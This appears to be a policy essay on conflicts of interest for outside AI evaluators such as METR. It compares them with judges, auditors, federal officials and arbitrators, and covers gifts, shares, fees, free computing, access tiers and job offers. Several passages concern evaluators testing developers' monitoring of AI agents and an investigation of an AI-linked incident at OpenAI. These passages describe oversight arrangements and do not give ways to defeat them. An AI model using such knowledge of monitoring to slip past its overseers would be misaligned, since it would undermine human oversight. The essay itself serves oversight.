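An AI developer creates a similar tie when it hires the same evaluator again, but the public is in a weaker position than Halliburton was. Parties to an arbitration usually have some say in who decides their dispute, and can go to court if they think the arbitrator is biased. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. In *Caperton*, the Supreme Court compared Blankenship's spending to choosing the judge in one's own case without the other side's consent.

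### Financial auditors

Under Rule 2-01(b), the SEC's general standard for auditors, an accountant is not independent if he or she is incapable of "objective and impartial judgment" on the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would think so. The profession calls the first test independence of mind and the second independence in appearance. Regulators rely heavily on the second because they can examine an auditor's contracts more easily than the auditor's state of mind.

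Ernst & Young, for example, audited the software company PeopleSoft while other parts of the firm worked with PeopleSoft on a software product and earned fees from installing its systems. In 2004 an administrative judge at the SEC ruled that the firm had not been independent, and barred it from accepting new publicly traded audit clients for six months. AI evaluators object to the same kind of tie in their open letter.

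### METR's question

METR has adapted the test for its own staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the wording from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest held by people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". In its public summary of the policy, METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports.

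Suppose a researcher testing a developer's monitoring system shares a flat with an engineer who built it. Most readers would trust the assessment less if they knew, so METR should give the work to someone else. If nobody else has the skills, a colleague could repeat the most important tests, and the report could mention the shared flat. But it would matter much less if the researcher had only proofread the introduction. METR's question sensibly distinguishes these two cases, which a simple list of ties would treat alike.

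The question has two weaknesses. METR's own staff decide what the outsider would think, much as Benjamin decided whether he was biased. METR's disclosures can also be much less detailed than the account its staff are supposed to imagine publishing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one METR report's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". The sentence doesn't specify how many staff, which companies, or what those people did on the assessment. Privacy is a good reason to leave out names, but METR could give the numbers and roles without them.

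Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated someone they audit.

The question Bak-Coleman quotes also covers only the staff who work on an assessment, and leaves out METR's donors, its free tokens and its hopes of future access. Bak-Coleman applies it more widely, to the money evaluators get from charities funded by billionaires who invest in AI companies, and to staff moving between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He is right that an outsider would care about these ties, but METR would need a broader question to address them all.

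### What the observer is like

These tests differ in who the outsider is. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting in *Caperton*, asked whether the majority meant a reasonable person, lawyer or judge. The choice matters because each would find different things suspicious. The SEC chose an investor, the person who relies on the audit. English law uses a neutral observer, but the law firm Slaughter and May points out that the International Bar Association's guidelines for arbitrators use the parties' point of view.

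METR's version of the test excludes only people affiliated with METR, so the imagined reader could be a friend at another evaluator, or even an employee of the developer. A better choice would be someone who relies on the report and has no career in the field, such as an official deciding whether to let a government department use the model.

The tests assume an observer who knows all the relevant facts about the tie, including any that the judge has forgotten, so suspicion based on gossip doesn't count. Such an observer would doubt the judge only to the extent that the tie really created a risk of bias. This makes the tests similar to those based on how strongly the tie would tempt the average judge.

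Actual readers know much less than the informed outsider in these tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers who can't see the evidence have more reason to care about METR's ties to Anthropic. METR can describe those ties fully even when it has to withhold evidence, because they aren't trade secrets that could help another developer.

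**How much doubt is enough.** *Porter* requires a real possibility of bias, which need not be more likely than not. The SEC's investor has to conclude that the auditor is incapable of impartial judgment, which sounds more demanding. METR requires only a material loss of trust. In the earlier example, a tie gave every model a 10% chance of clearance regardless of the tests, which raised the share of dangerous models among those cleared from 2.3% to 3.2%. A court would probably see a real possibility of bias. An investor might still think the evaluator capable of impartial judgment, since the tests decide the result nine times out of ten. Under METR's question, the answer depends on whether that rise is material. It probably is to an official choosing a model for a hospital, but less so to someone who wants help with recipes.

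Someone can apply these tests before the work starts, while the evaluator can still be replaced, or after the report is published. Building Law Monthly's *Arbitrations, multiple references and apparent bias* explains that the observer in *Halliburton* considered the facts known at the date of the first court hearing. By then the arbitrator had had a chance to explain why he had not disclosed the extra appointments. An observer who learned of them on the day he accepted them would not have heard that explanation.

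### One review and two observers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, and it saw a draft about two weeks before METR finished. METR then removed one significant criticism and one minor one, and the final version agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. A fair-minded observer who knew only these facts would see a real possibility that METR had softened the review to get it published.

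A second observer who had the same facts and had also read the rest of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) would know what the significant criticism was and why METR removed it. The criticism concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model met its threshold for automating research, but one had never directly answered the question. METR removed the criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. It described the change in an appendix and wrote a separate version of the review for the uncorrected report.

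METR also continued to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The lowest probability staff could choose in the survey was "less than 50%", which covers everything from almost no risk to nearly even odds. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. The second observer would probably find METR impartial.

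Both observers are equally reasonable, and they disagree only because they have different information. Whoever decides what goes into the file therefore has a lot of control over the verdict. A developer could include every reassuring fact about a review and leave out its plans to offer the evaluator more work.

Extra information can count against an evaluator too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes a hypothetical evaluator, Andy, whose sister runs the developer he is assessing. During the assessment she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. A reader who knew only Andy's current employer and his favourable report might have no doubts, but would surely have some after learning of the offer. Bak-Coleman says the employment check in AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations, doesn't cover pending job offers.

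The date could also change the answer in METR's case. On 6 March, when the official review began, METR had not yet criticised the evidence and nobody knew whether Anthropic would use its veto. The second observer would have known little except that a company could suppress an unfavourable review of itself, which is a good reason for doubt. METR wanted to remove the general veto, and Reuters reported in October that Anthropic could no longer veto METR's findings on risks, though it could still require narrow redactions.

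An observer should also be wary of treating criticism in a finished review as proof of independence, because an evaluator who wanted to please a developer could criticise a survey and still approve the model. METR's criticisms are better evidence of independence because they concerned the main support for Anthropic's argument.

### Objections and replies

Roberts thought the standard in *Caperton* was too vague to use. He listed 40 questions it left open, such as how much money is too much, how long the risk of bias lasts, and whether a judge's votes against a supporter in other cases count. He also doubted the majority's assurance that such cases would be rare. The Supreme Court had once created a rule on civil penalties for "the rare case" and abandoned it eight years later as unworkable. The majority replied that its earlier rulings on judicial bias had used similarly imprecise language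 without causing a flood of claims.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for a constitutional right, which any losing party can invoke, than for an evaluator's internal policy. Evaluators can also reduce vagueness with examples. The International Bar Association sorts arbitrators' ties into red, orange and green lists by how serious they are, and evaluators could do the same with flatmates, former employers and research contracts. They would still need to ask what an informed outsider would think about ties not on the lists.

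Hindsight is harder to remove, because an old consulting fee will look far more suspicious if a model the evaluator cleared later causes harm. People who dislike a finding also have a reason to look for ties. As with the estimates of risk and cost, someone outside the project should answer the question and record the answer before testing starts. That person should ask it again if circumstances change, for example if the evaluator receives a job offer, but should not treat the outcome as a new tie.

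Another difficulty is that the public may be suspicious without good evidence. In September a post alleging that METR had conflicts of interest through its donors drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which had not checked the claims. Benjamin faced similar suspicion when Caperton produced a poll in which more than 67% of West Virginians doubted that he would be fair. He called the poll unreliable and warned against a standard based on "supposition, innuendo, half-truths". His own impartiality was in question, but his point is sound. The Supreme Court ruled against him without relying on the poll, and looked instead at what Blankenship had spent and when.

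Bak-Coleman thinks oversight is legitimate only if the public can trust evaluators, so a test based on an imaginary reader would not satisfy him. Real distrust matters, but mainly as a reason to publish more. If people remain suspicious after seeing the full facts, the evaluator should consider whether they have noticed something its staff missed.

Insiders can be too relaxed about their own customs. The UK Supreme Court takes account of the particular characteristics of international arbitration, and in some trades arbitrators routinely accept overlapping appointments. An observer who knows that these appointments are routine may reasonably be less alarmed by them. But if the observer also adopts the trade's opinion of its customs, the test can only reproduce the insiders' view.

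An outsider might question some customs in AI evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In the month it was published, six METR employees were using Anthropic's hardware and office space. People in the field regard this as good access, but an outsider might see it as operational dependence.

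Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same arrangement in another industry. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" got its money from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". The comparison is a good way to notice ties that have become familiar, and evaluators could use it when they apply METR's question. It works better for donations and friendships than for access, since anyone can buy petrol and test it without the oil company's help.

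## Fixed limits and banned ties

If a contractor offers a US federal employee a $25 lunch, the employee has to decline it or pay for all of it, because the limit is $20. Rules like this cap a benefit or ban a tie regardless of why anyone offered it, whether it influenced the recipient, or how it would look to an informed outsider. Governments and professional bodies wrote most of them for officials, accountants and arbitrators, so few AI evaluators have to obey them, but evaluators and lawmakers could copy them.

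### Gifts

The $20 limit comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts*. In the text current on 10 August 2026, executive-branch employees may accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per occasion from one source, and up to $50 a year from that source. Cash and shares don't qualify. A company and its staff count as one source, so if four employees of a contractor each give an official a $10 present, they use up $40 of the year's allowance. An official must refuse a $120 clock even if employees of six different contractors each put in $20 for it. A separate exception covers presents from relatives and friends, and one relevant factor is whether the friend paid personally.

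Under these rules, an embedded evaluator who accepted a $9 drink from the developer every Friday would exceed the $50 annual limit in the sixth week. Regular gifts can be improper even below the limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of a hospital purchasing agent who accepts a sandwich and a soft drink from drug company representatives week after week, although each lunch costs less than $6 and no company exceeds $50 a year. DeJong and colleagues' study of drug company meals suggests that even a single gift worth less than $20 may matter.

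The IESBA code, reproduced in ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), bars auditors from accepting gifts or hospitality from an audit client unless the value is "trivial and inconsequential". The AI news outlet Transformer instead gives its journalists a limit of about $50 in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), which allows a tote bag or a coffee but not a fancy dinner. The outlet also pays its own travel costs when it covers company events.

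### Shares, jobs and other services

Section 208 of title 18, the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. An official who owns shares in a company breaks the law even by ruling against it. The ban remains in force, and the Code of Federal Regulations restated it in July 2026. Small holdings can be exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for one securities exemption from $5,000 to $15,000.

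Under Rule 2-01(c) in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, as it stood in April 2026, an audit firm is not independent if the firm, a member of the audit team, or that person's spouse or dependant directly owns even one share in the client.

People who inherit shares, or receive them as an unsolicited gift, have up to 30 days to sell. The evaluator who inherited $40,000 of a developer's shares could have tested its model the following week, provided she sold them as soon as practicable. But the 30 days start only when the owner has the right to sell, so the period might not start for years if the developer is private. Under the stricter IESBA code, members of an audit team must dispose of inherited shares immediately.

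The SEC also bars auditors from taking a fee that depends on a result for any service to an audit client, even if the fee for the audit itself is flat. The auditor's professional staff may not work for the client or sit on its board. Rule 2-01(c) lists ten kinds of non-audit service that auditors may not sell to an audit client, including designing its financial information systems, carrying out management functions and recruiting its executives. Several of these would leave auditors checking their own work. A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from building a developer's monitoring system and then assessing how well it works.

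### Whose ties count

A ban on owning shares would achieve little if the evaluator's spouse could own them instead. Section 208 therefore treats the interests of an official's spouse, minor children, business partners and employer as the official's own, along with those of any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job.

The SEC's rules on auditor independence cover fewer relatives for most investments than for jobs. Shares in the client count if they belong to the auditor's spouse or dependant, but usually not if they belong to a parent, sibling or adult child. A job at the client counts if any of these relatives holds it and either works on the client's accounts or can influence its financial statements.

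These lists differ on an evaluator whose sister works at a developer. Section 208 doesn't include siblings. Under the SEC's rule, the sister's job would count if she were the developer's finance director but not if she were the engineer who built the model. An AI version would need to reverse that, since the evaluator is judging the engineer's work. The lists also differ on unmarried couples, since section 208 covers only a "spouse" while the SEC's rule includes a "spousal equivalent".

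The SEC's investment ban covers the audit team, everyone who supervises the audit up to the firm's chief executive, and the other partners in the lead partner's office. A similar rule at an evaluator with 30 staff in one building would probably cover most of the senior people.

### How long a tie lasts

A member of an audit team must wait out a cooling-off period of at least a year before taking a job such as the client's finance director. If the client hires them sooner, the audit firm loses its independence. The SEC requires the person to have been off the team for the full year before the current audit began, so someone who leaves partway through an audit may have to wait well over a year. People who worked ten hours or less on the audit are exempt, unless they led it or reviewed its quality.

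In the other direction, a client's former employee may join the audit firm without a fixed wait, but the SEC bars them from helping audit any period in which they worked for the client. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer who left a developer for an evaluator could not assess a model the developer built while she was there, but could assess a later one. This seems more sensible than a fixed wait because it removes the risk of her judging her own work, though it doesn't address old friendships or shares she still holds in the developer.

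Job negotiations need a faster response. The SEC expects the largest audit firms to make staff promptly report any job talks with a client, to take those staff off the audit at once, and to review the work they have already done. Under a similar rule, Andy, the hypothetical evaluator whose sister offers him a job during an assessment, would have to hand the assessment to a colleague.

Some rules cover past ties without banning them. The standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, covers support for the work itself with no time limit, and most other financial ties from the previous 36 months. Arbitrators also generally look back three years. According to the National Law Review, the SEC's 2020 amendments shortened the period that auditors must check to the one year before an American company first registers with the agency.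 These periods seem to be based more on convention than on any measurement of how quickly loyalty fades.

### Dependence on one client

IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, and the current code keeps the same figures. The limits are strictest for "public interest entities", such as listed companies. If such a client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees, the firm must tell the client's board. If this happens two years running, the firm must have an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it issues its opinion, provided the review could sufficiently reduce the threat to the firm's independence. After five such years, the firm must stop auditing that client. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years, and the remedy is an outside review.

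The UK is stricter. According to ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, a firm should not accept or keep an audit client if it expects that client's fees to regularly exceed 15% of the firm's income.

Suppose a small evaluator earns $4 million a year in fees, of which $700,000 comes from one developer. The developer's share is

$700,000 ÷ $4,000,000 = 17.5%

This is above the 15% cap, which would allow $600,000. To meet the cap, the evaluator would have to give up about $118,000 of the developer's work or earn about $667,000 more from other clients. Giving up $100,000 would not be enough, because the evaluator's total income would fall too. Under the IESBA rules, the evaluator has to tell the developer's board in the first year, consider an outside review in the second, and drop the developer after the fifth. Under the UK rule, it should not continue if it expects the share to stay this high.

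Now suppose the developer also provides free computing with a list price of $1 million, which costs the developer $250,000 to supply. Testing the developer's own models uses $800,000 of it at list price, and the evaluator spends the remaining $200,000 on its own research. IESBA defines audit fees as "fees or other types of remuneration", so there is an argument for including at least some of this. Whatever the evaluator includes has to go into both the developer's contribution and the total:

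| What counts | From the developer | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees only | $700,000 | $4,000,000 | 17.5% |
| Fees and all computing, at list price | $1,700,000 | $5,000,000 | 34.0% |
| Fees and all computing, at the developer's cost | $950,000 | $4,250,000 | 22.4% |
| Fees and spare computing, at list price | $900,000 | $4,200,000 | 21.4% |

At list price, the share almost doubles and passes even the 30% threshold. Computing can also push an evaluator over the cap when fees alone would not. If the developer paid $500,000 of the $4 million, or 12.5%, about $118,000 of computing would bring its share to 15%.

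List price is easy to check, and the Department of the Interior tells its staff to value small gifts at retail market value. But the developer sets the list price. If it halved its prices, the 34% would fall to 26.7%, even though the evaluator would depend on it just as much. A better measure is what the evaluator would lose by upsetting the developer. It would lose $200,000 of computing for its own research, but would no longer need the $800,000 for testing the developer's models. The 21.4% figure, which counts only the research computing, therefore seems the fairest, although an evaluator could easily publish the others too.

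Many evaluators are nonprofits, which may receive grants as well as fees. IESBA measures a client's share of the firm's fees, not of all its income. If half of the $4 million were grants, the developer's share of fees would be 35%. Unless the donors own shares in the developer, it is reasonable to count grants as part of the total, because they make an evaluator less dependent on its clients.

A 15% cap may also be impossible for a specialist evaluator to meet, because few companies build the most advanced models. If all of an evaluator's fees came from the six companies that signed September's White House accord, at least one of them would provide a sixth (16.7%) or more of the total. The evaluator would need at least seven paying clients to stay under the cap. Specialists would therefore need a higher cap or income from other sources. An evaluator that charges nothing, however, would meet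 any fee cap, even if it could not work without the developer's goodwill.

### Graded lists

A ban treats a tie as either acceptable or not. The International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024) sort ties into four grades. Shares appear in all of them, depending on how much the arbitrator owns and whether the company is listed:

| List | Example | What happens |
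|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | A significant financial interest in a party | The arbitrator must decline |
| Waivable red | Shares in a privately held party | The arbitrator may serve only if the parties expressly agree |
| Orange | A material holding in a listed party | The arbitrator must disclose it, and may serve if nobody objects in time |
| Green | An insignificant holding in a listed party | The arbitrator need not disclose it |

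Many of the orange ties are recent professional ones. An arbitrator has to disclose having been appointed by the same party two or more times in the past three years, or having acted as its lawyer or expert witness in that time. The orange list also includes close friendship or enmity with a party's director. By the standard for repeat appointments, an evaluator would have to disclose having assessed one developer's models twice in the past three years.

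The International Bar Association accepts that repeat appointments may have different consequences in maritime, sports and commodities disputes, where arbitrators may come from a small, specialised pool. AI evaluation is also a small field, but the association's orange and waivable red lists rely on parties who can object or consent. The public can't do either in an AI evaluation, so a regulator or some other body would have to do it on the public's behalf.

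### Certainty and its costs

Fixed limits make it easy to know what is allowed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), an employee who accepts a gift that qualifies for an exception has not broken the gift rules, even if somebody later finds it suspicious. Fixed limits are also easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare a receipt or a list of shareholdings with the limit. Software can do some of this checking, though it could not check motives, and the SEC expects the largest audit firms to have an automated system for finding prohibited investments.

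Fixed limits also let people refuse or forbid a benefit without accusing anyone. If nobody at an evaluator's organisation may own a developer's shares, she can turn them down without suggesting that the developer was trying to influence her, and her employer doesn't have to suggest that she would have let it.

However, any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since an evaluator that gets 15.1% of its fees from one developer is hardly more dependent than one that gets 14.9%. A cut-off also gives people a target to stay under. If a developer's share alternated each year between 25% and 14%, it would average 19.5% but never exceed 15% two years running, so IESBA's rule would never require a review.

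Exceptions to bans also create loopholes. The SEC's ban on contingent payments has an exception for some tax work. In 2004 the SEC's chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, rejected an argument by some accounting firms that would have weakened the ban for tax services, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Slams 'Contingent Fee' Loophole* (2004).

Some limits are less simple than they look. When IESBA was drafting its fee rules, the South African audit regulator IRBA warned that the complexity and judgment in the calculations could make the rules less effective. The four answers in the computing example illustrate this problem.

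Rigid rules can also ban harmless ties. When the SEC amended its auditor rules in 2020, it said in *Qualifications of Accountants* that it wanted to focus on relationships more likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. TXCPA objected in *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) that the changes ignored whether audit firms were obeying the existing rules. This complaint is fair, because a limit is easy to enforce only if somebody checks compliance.

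### Why most systems add a general standard

A list of banned ties can miss a benefit like the vice-president's $2 million research contract. If the evaluator were an auditor, the contract might break none of the SEC's specific bans, even though it arrived a week before the report. The ban on business relationships with a client does not cover professional services, and research on a different subject is not among the ten services that auditors may not sell. The contract could still fail the SEC's general standard, because a reasonable investor might doubt the auditor's impartiality. The SEC says its specific bans are not a complete list of the ways to fail that standard.

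Other systems also combine fixed rules with general standards. The arbitration guidelines put their general standards above their lists, so a tie from four years ago may still need disclosure. Federal employees are advised to decline even a permitted gift if it would make a reasonable person question their integrity. An older American accounting rule, in the PCAOB's *Independence, Integrity, and Objectivity*, explains that no list could cover every situation that might make an accountant look less than independent.

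Adding a general standard makes the rules less certain, since people who obey every limit may still have to withdraw. But the limits settle most cases with little effort, leaving fewer to dispute.

A general standard covers ties that the limits miss, but it doesn't help when a limit would exclude an irreplaceable expert. Some systems have separate exceptions for that, and someone other than the expert usually decides. An audit firm that has exceeded the 15% cap for five years may stay on for a compelling public-interest reason, such as a lack of other suitable firms, but only if a regulator or professional body agrees and an outside accountant reviews each later audit before the firm issues its opinion. Small audit firms are exempt from the SEC's rule that lead partners must step aside after five years, provided the American audit regulator reviews the work at least every three years. Under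 section 208, the official who appoints a member of a federal advisory committee can certify in writing that the need for that person outweighs the conflict, and anyone can ask to see the certificate.

AI evaluators will need exceptions like these more often than auditors do, because there are so few evaluators. A developer shouldn't grant the exceptions itself, since it could use that power to keep the evaluators it likes best.

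## AI evaluators: access, free computing, donors and job offers

AI evaluators have started writing their own conflict-of-interest rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the most detailed set, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. The rules deal fairly well with ownership and fees, but they are weaker on the benefits that matter most to evaluators: continued access to models, free computing, donations and jobs.

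### The forum's standard and its letter

AEF-1 sets conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. One condition, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including any equity stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in the evaluator. On the checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

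A developer's control over an evaluator therefore breaches the standard even if the evaluator discloses it. For lesser conflicts, the disclosure condition works much like the orange list for arbitrators, except that the people who rely on an evaluation can't object to the evaluator.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators, the forum published an open letter on the terms they should have. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains the ban on other significant business with developers, and also rules out:

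- ownership or governance of the evaluator by a developer
- any payment "or other reward" that depends on the findings
- redactions for any purpose except protecting intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

Under the letter's terms, evaluators would keep full editorial control, could speak directly to a developer's board, and would have the same access as senior employees who do similar work. Developers could not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding would be secure enough for them to believe they were safe from retaliation. The signatories want several organisations embedded at each developer and evaluators to be free to reveal where they disagree.

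More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and Transluce now puts the number above 200. They include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also people who run or work for evaluators and would benefit from more embedded evaluation and the promised secure funding. The ban on other business with developers would cost some of them money, so self-interest doesn't explain that part of the letter well.

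The phrase "other reward" could be the most useful in the letter. If it includes access, a developer gives a contingent reward when it invites an evaluator back because the last report was favorable, even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

### What the checklist misses

Bak-Coleman published his criticisms of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. People involved in the project had sent him the standard after he wrote a post about the forum's ties to industry. He complains that the 19-page standard does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references are to the forum's own work. His more important criticisms are about specific gaps in the standard.

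The employment question covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the published safety documentation for its model GPT-4o. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the model. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist omits the earlier job.

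These cases differ in seriousness. The first researcher helped judge a model whose risks he had been paid to consider, which is close to reviewing his own work. The second may have left OpenAI before the period METR assessed. If so, a rule like the SEC's would have let him take part, though a journal's rule would still have required him to disclose the job.

AEF-1's condition on control also covers only the developer under evaluation. A rival could control the evaluator without breaching the condition, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake the rival held. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

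Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November 2026 as one of its first embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, though Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which might give Goodfire's shareholders a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. There is no reason to expect these opposing interests to cancel out, and a reader can't tell which is stronger. OpenAI has three other outside groups, so it could let Goodfire contribute technical findings while another group writes the conclusions that affect Anthropic's market position.

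He also thinks the standard is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. In his invented case, Andy gives his shares in the developer to his sister before he sets up as an evaluator, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal the gift.

The general condition on disclosure seems to cover Andy's shares, his sister and her job offer, since all are potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The gaps are therefore mostly in the checklist. They still matter, because a busy evaluator who has truthfully answered "no" to every question may feel there is nothing left to disclose. The forum could fix the employment question by replacing "simultaneously" with a period such as the past four years and adding job talks. A checklist question about the hope of future access would be harder to write.

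### Access

Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

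METR is in the third tier. Its staff have access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

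A company has good reason to give a new evaluator limited access at first and extend it as trust grows. But SecureBio is now judging Anthropic's work while hoping for wider access, which Anthropic will decide on afterwards. There is no evidence that this has softened SecureBio's review or that Anthropic intended it to. Still, the prospect could influence SecureBio in the same way as a remark about next year's testing budget. Anthropic could remove most of the problem by stating in advance what earns wider access, such as handling confidential material safely, and by having someone who has not seen the findings make the decision.

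#### Evidence that access affects evaluators' decisions

METR has provided unusually direct evidence that evaluators' need for access affects their work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they monitored those models. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions.

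METR let any company withdraw without public notice until the company had approved the use of its confidential information. METR objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. METR stands by its conclusions.

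Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, although an evaluator should apply the same standard to weak claims that flatter a company. A company's right to withdraw silently is more serious. If every company with an embarrassing result withdraws, the report will contain only reassuring results and readers won't know that anything is missing, even if METR describes each remaining company with complete honesty.

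METR deserves credit for admitting all this, since many organisations would not have, but it could describe only the effects it had noticed. The negotiation experiment by Moore and colleagues suggests that people who admit some bias may still badly underestimate it.

#### When a decision about access is improper

Developers have to make decisions about access, so a definition has to separate proper decisions from improper ones. A reasonable test is whether the developer would have made the same decision if the findings had been favourable.

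A developer can suspend an evaluator's access for leaking a confidential file, whatever the evaluator's report concluded. If an evaluator publishes an accurate but damaging report and the developer cuts off its access the next day, the decision fails the test. The report is already public, but the punishment can still influence the evaluator's later work, and other evaluators will learn from it. Threatening such a punishment is improper even if the developer never carries it out.

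The test also applies to extra access. An evaluator who finds something odd in the last week may need ten more days with the model, and granting the extra time helps them reach a better judgment. If the developer also offers early access to its next model that week for the evaluator's unrelated research, the offer doesn't help the current evaluation. It is improper if the developer makes it to get a more favorable report, and even without that motive the evaluator should postpone the discussion.

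The hardest case to judge is a developer that doesn't renew an evaluator's agreement. It may have found a better evaluator, or it may be punishing the old one, and outsiders rarely have enough information to tell. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic partly because Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority at its own discretion. Developers have the same power over nearly every evaluator.

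Contracts can reduce the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators and developers agree terms in advance, and that a developer give a specific reason when it refuses information an evaluator requests. A developer could also be required to give a specific reason when it ends or declines to renew access, and to report that reason to its board and, where possible, the public.

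Longer agreements would also help. Protos reports that Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR in September, and an evaluator with such a short agreement soon needs a new one. Under a two-year agreement with quarterly reports, seven of the eight reports would come out at least three months before the agreement ended. A long agreement protects evaluators only if the developer can't terminate it at will.

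#### Control over the evidence

A developer can influence an evaluation by choosing what the evaluator sees. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that embedding evaluators in the company is itself a conflict of interest. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, assembled the data, supplied the computing credits and the desk, held redaction rights and added one of the seven questions.

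Some of these complaints are more serious than others. Investigators need a place to work, and a developer may suggest a useful question. The choice of period and data matters more because it limits what investigators can find, so they should be able to change both. Working at OpenAI has not stopped evaluators from criticising it. METR's *Updates* page describes a later project in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

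Evaluators also need the developer's employees to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened employees may tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may never know what they left out. Also in October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

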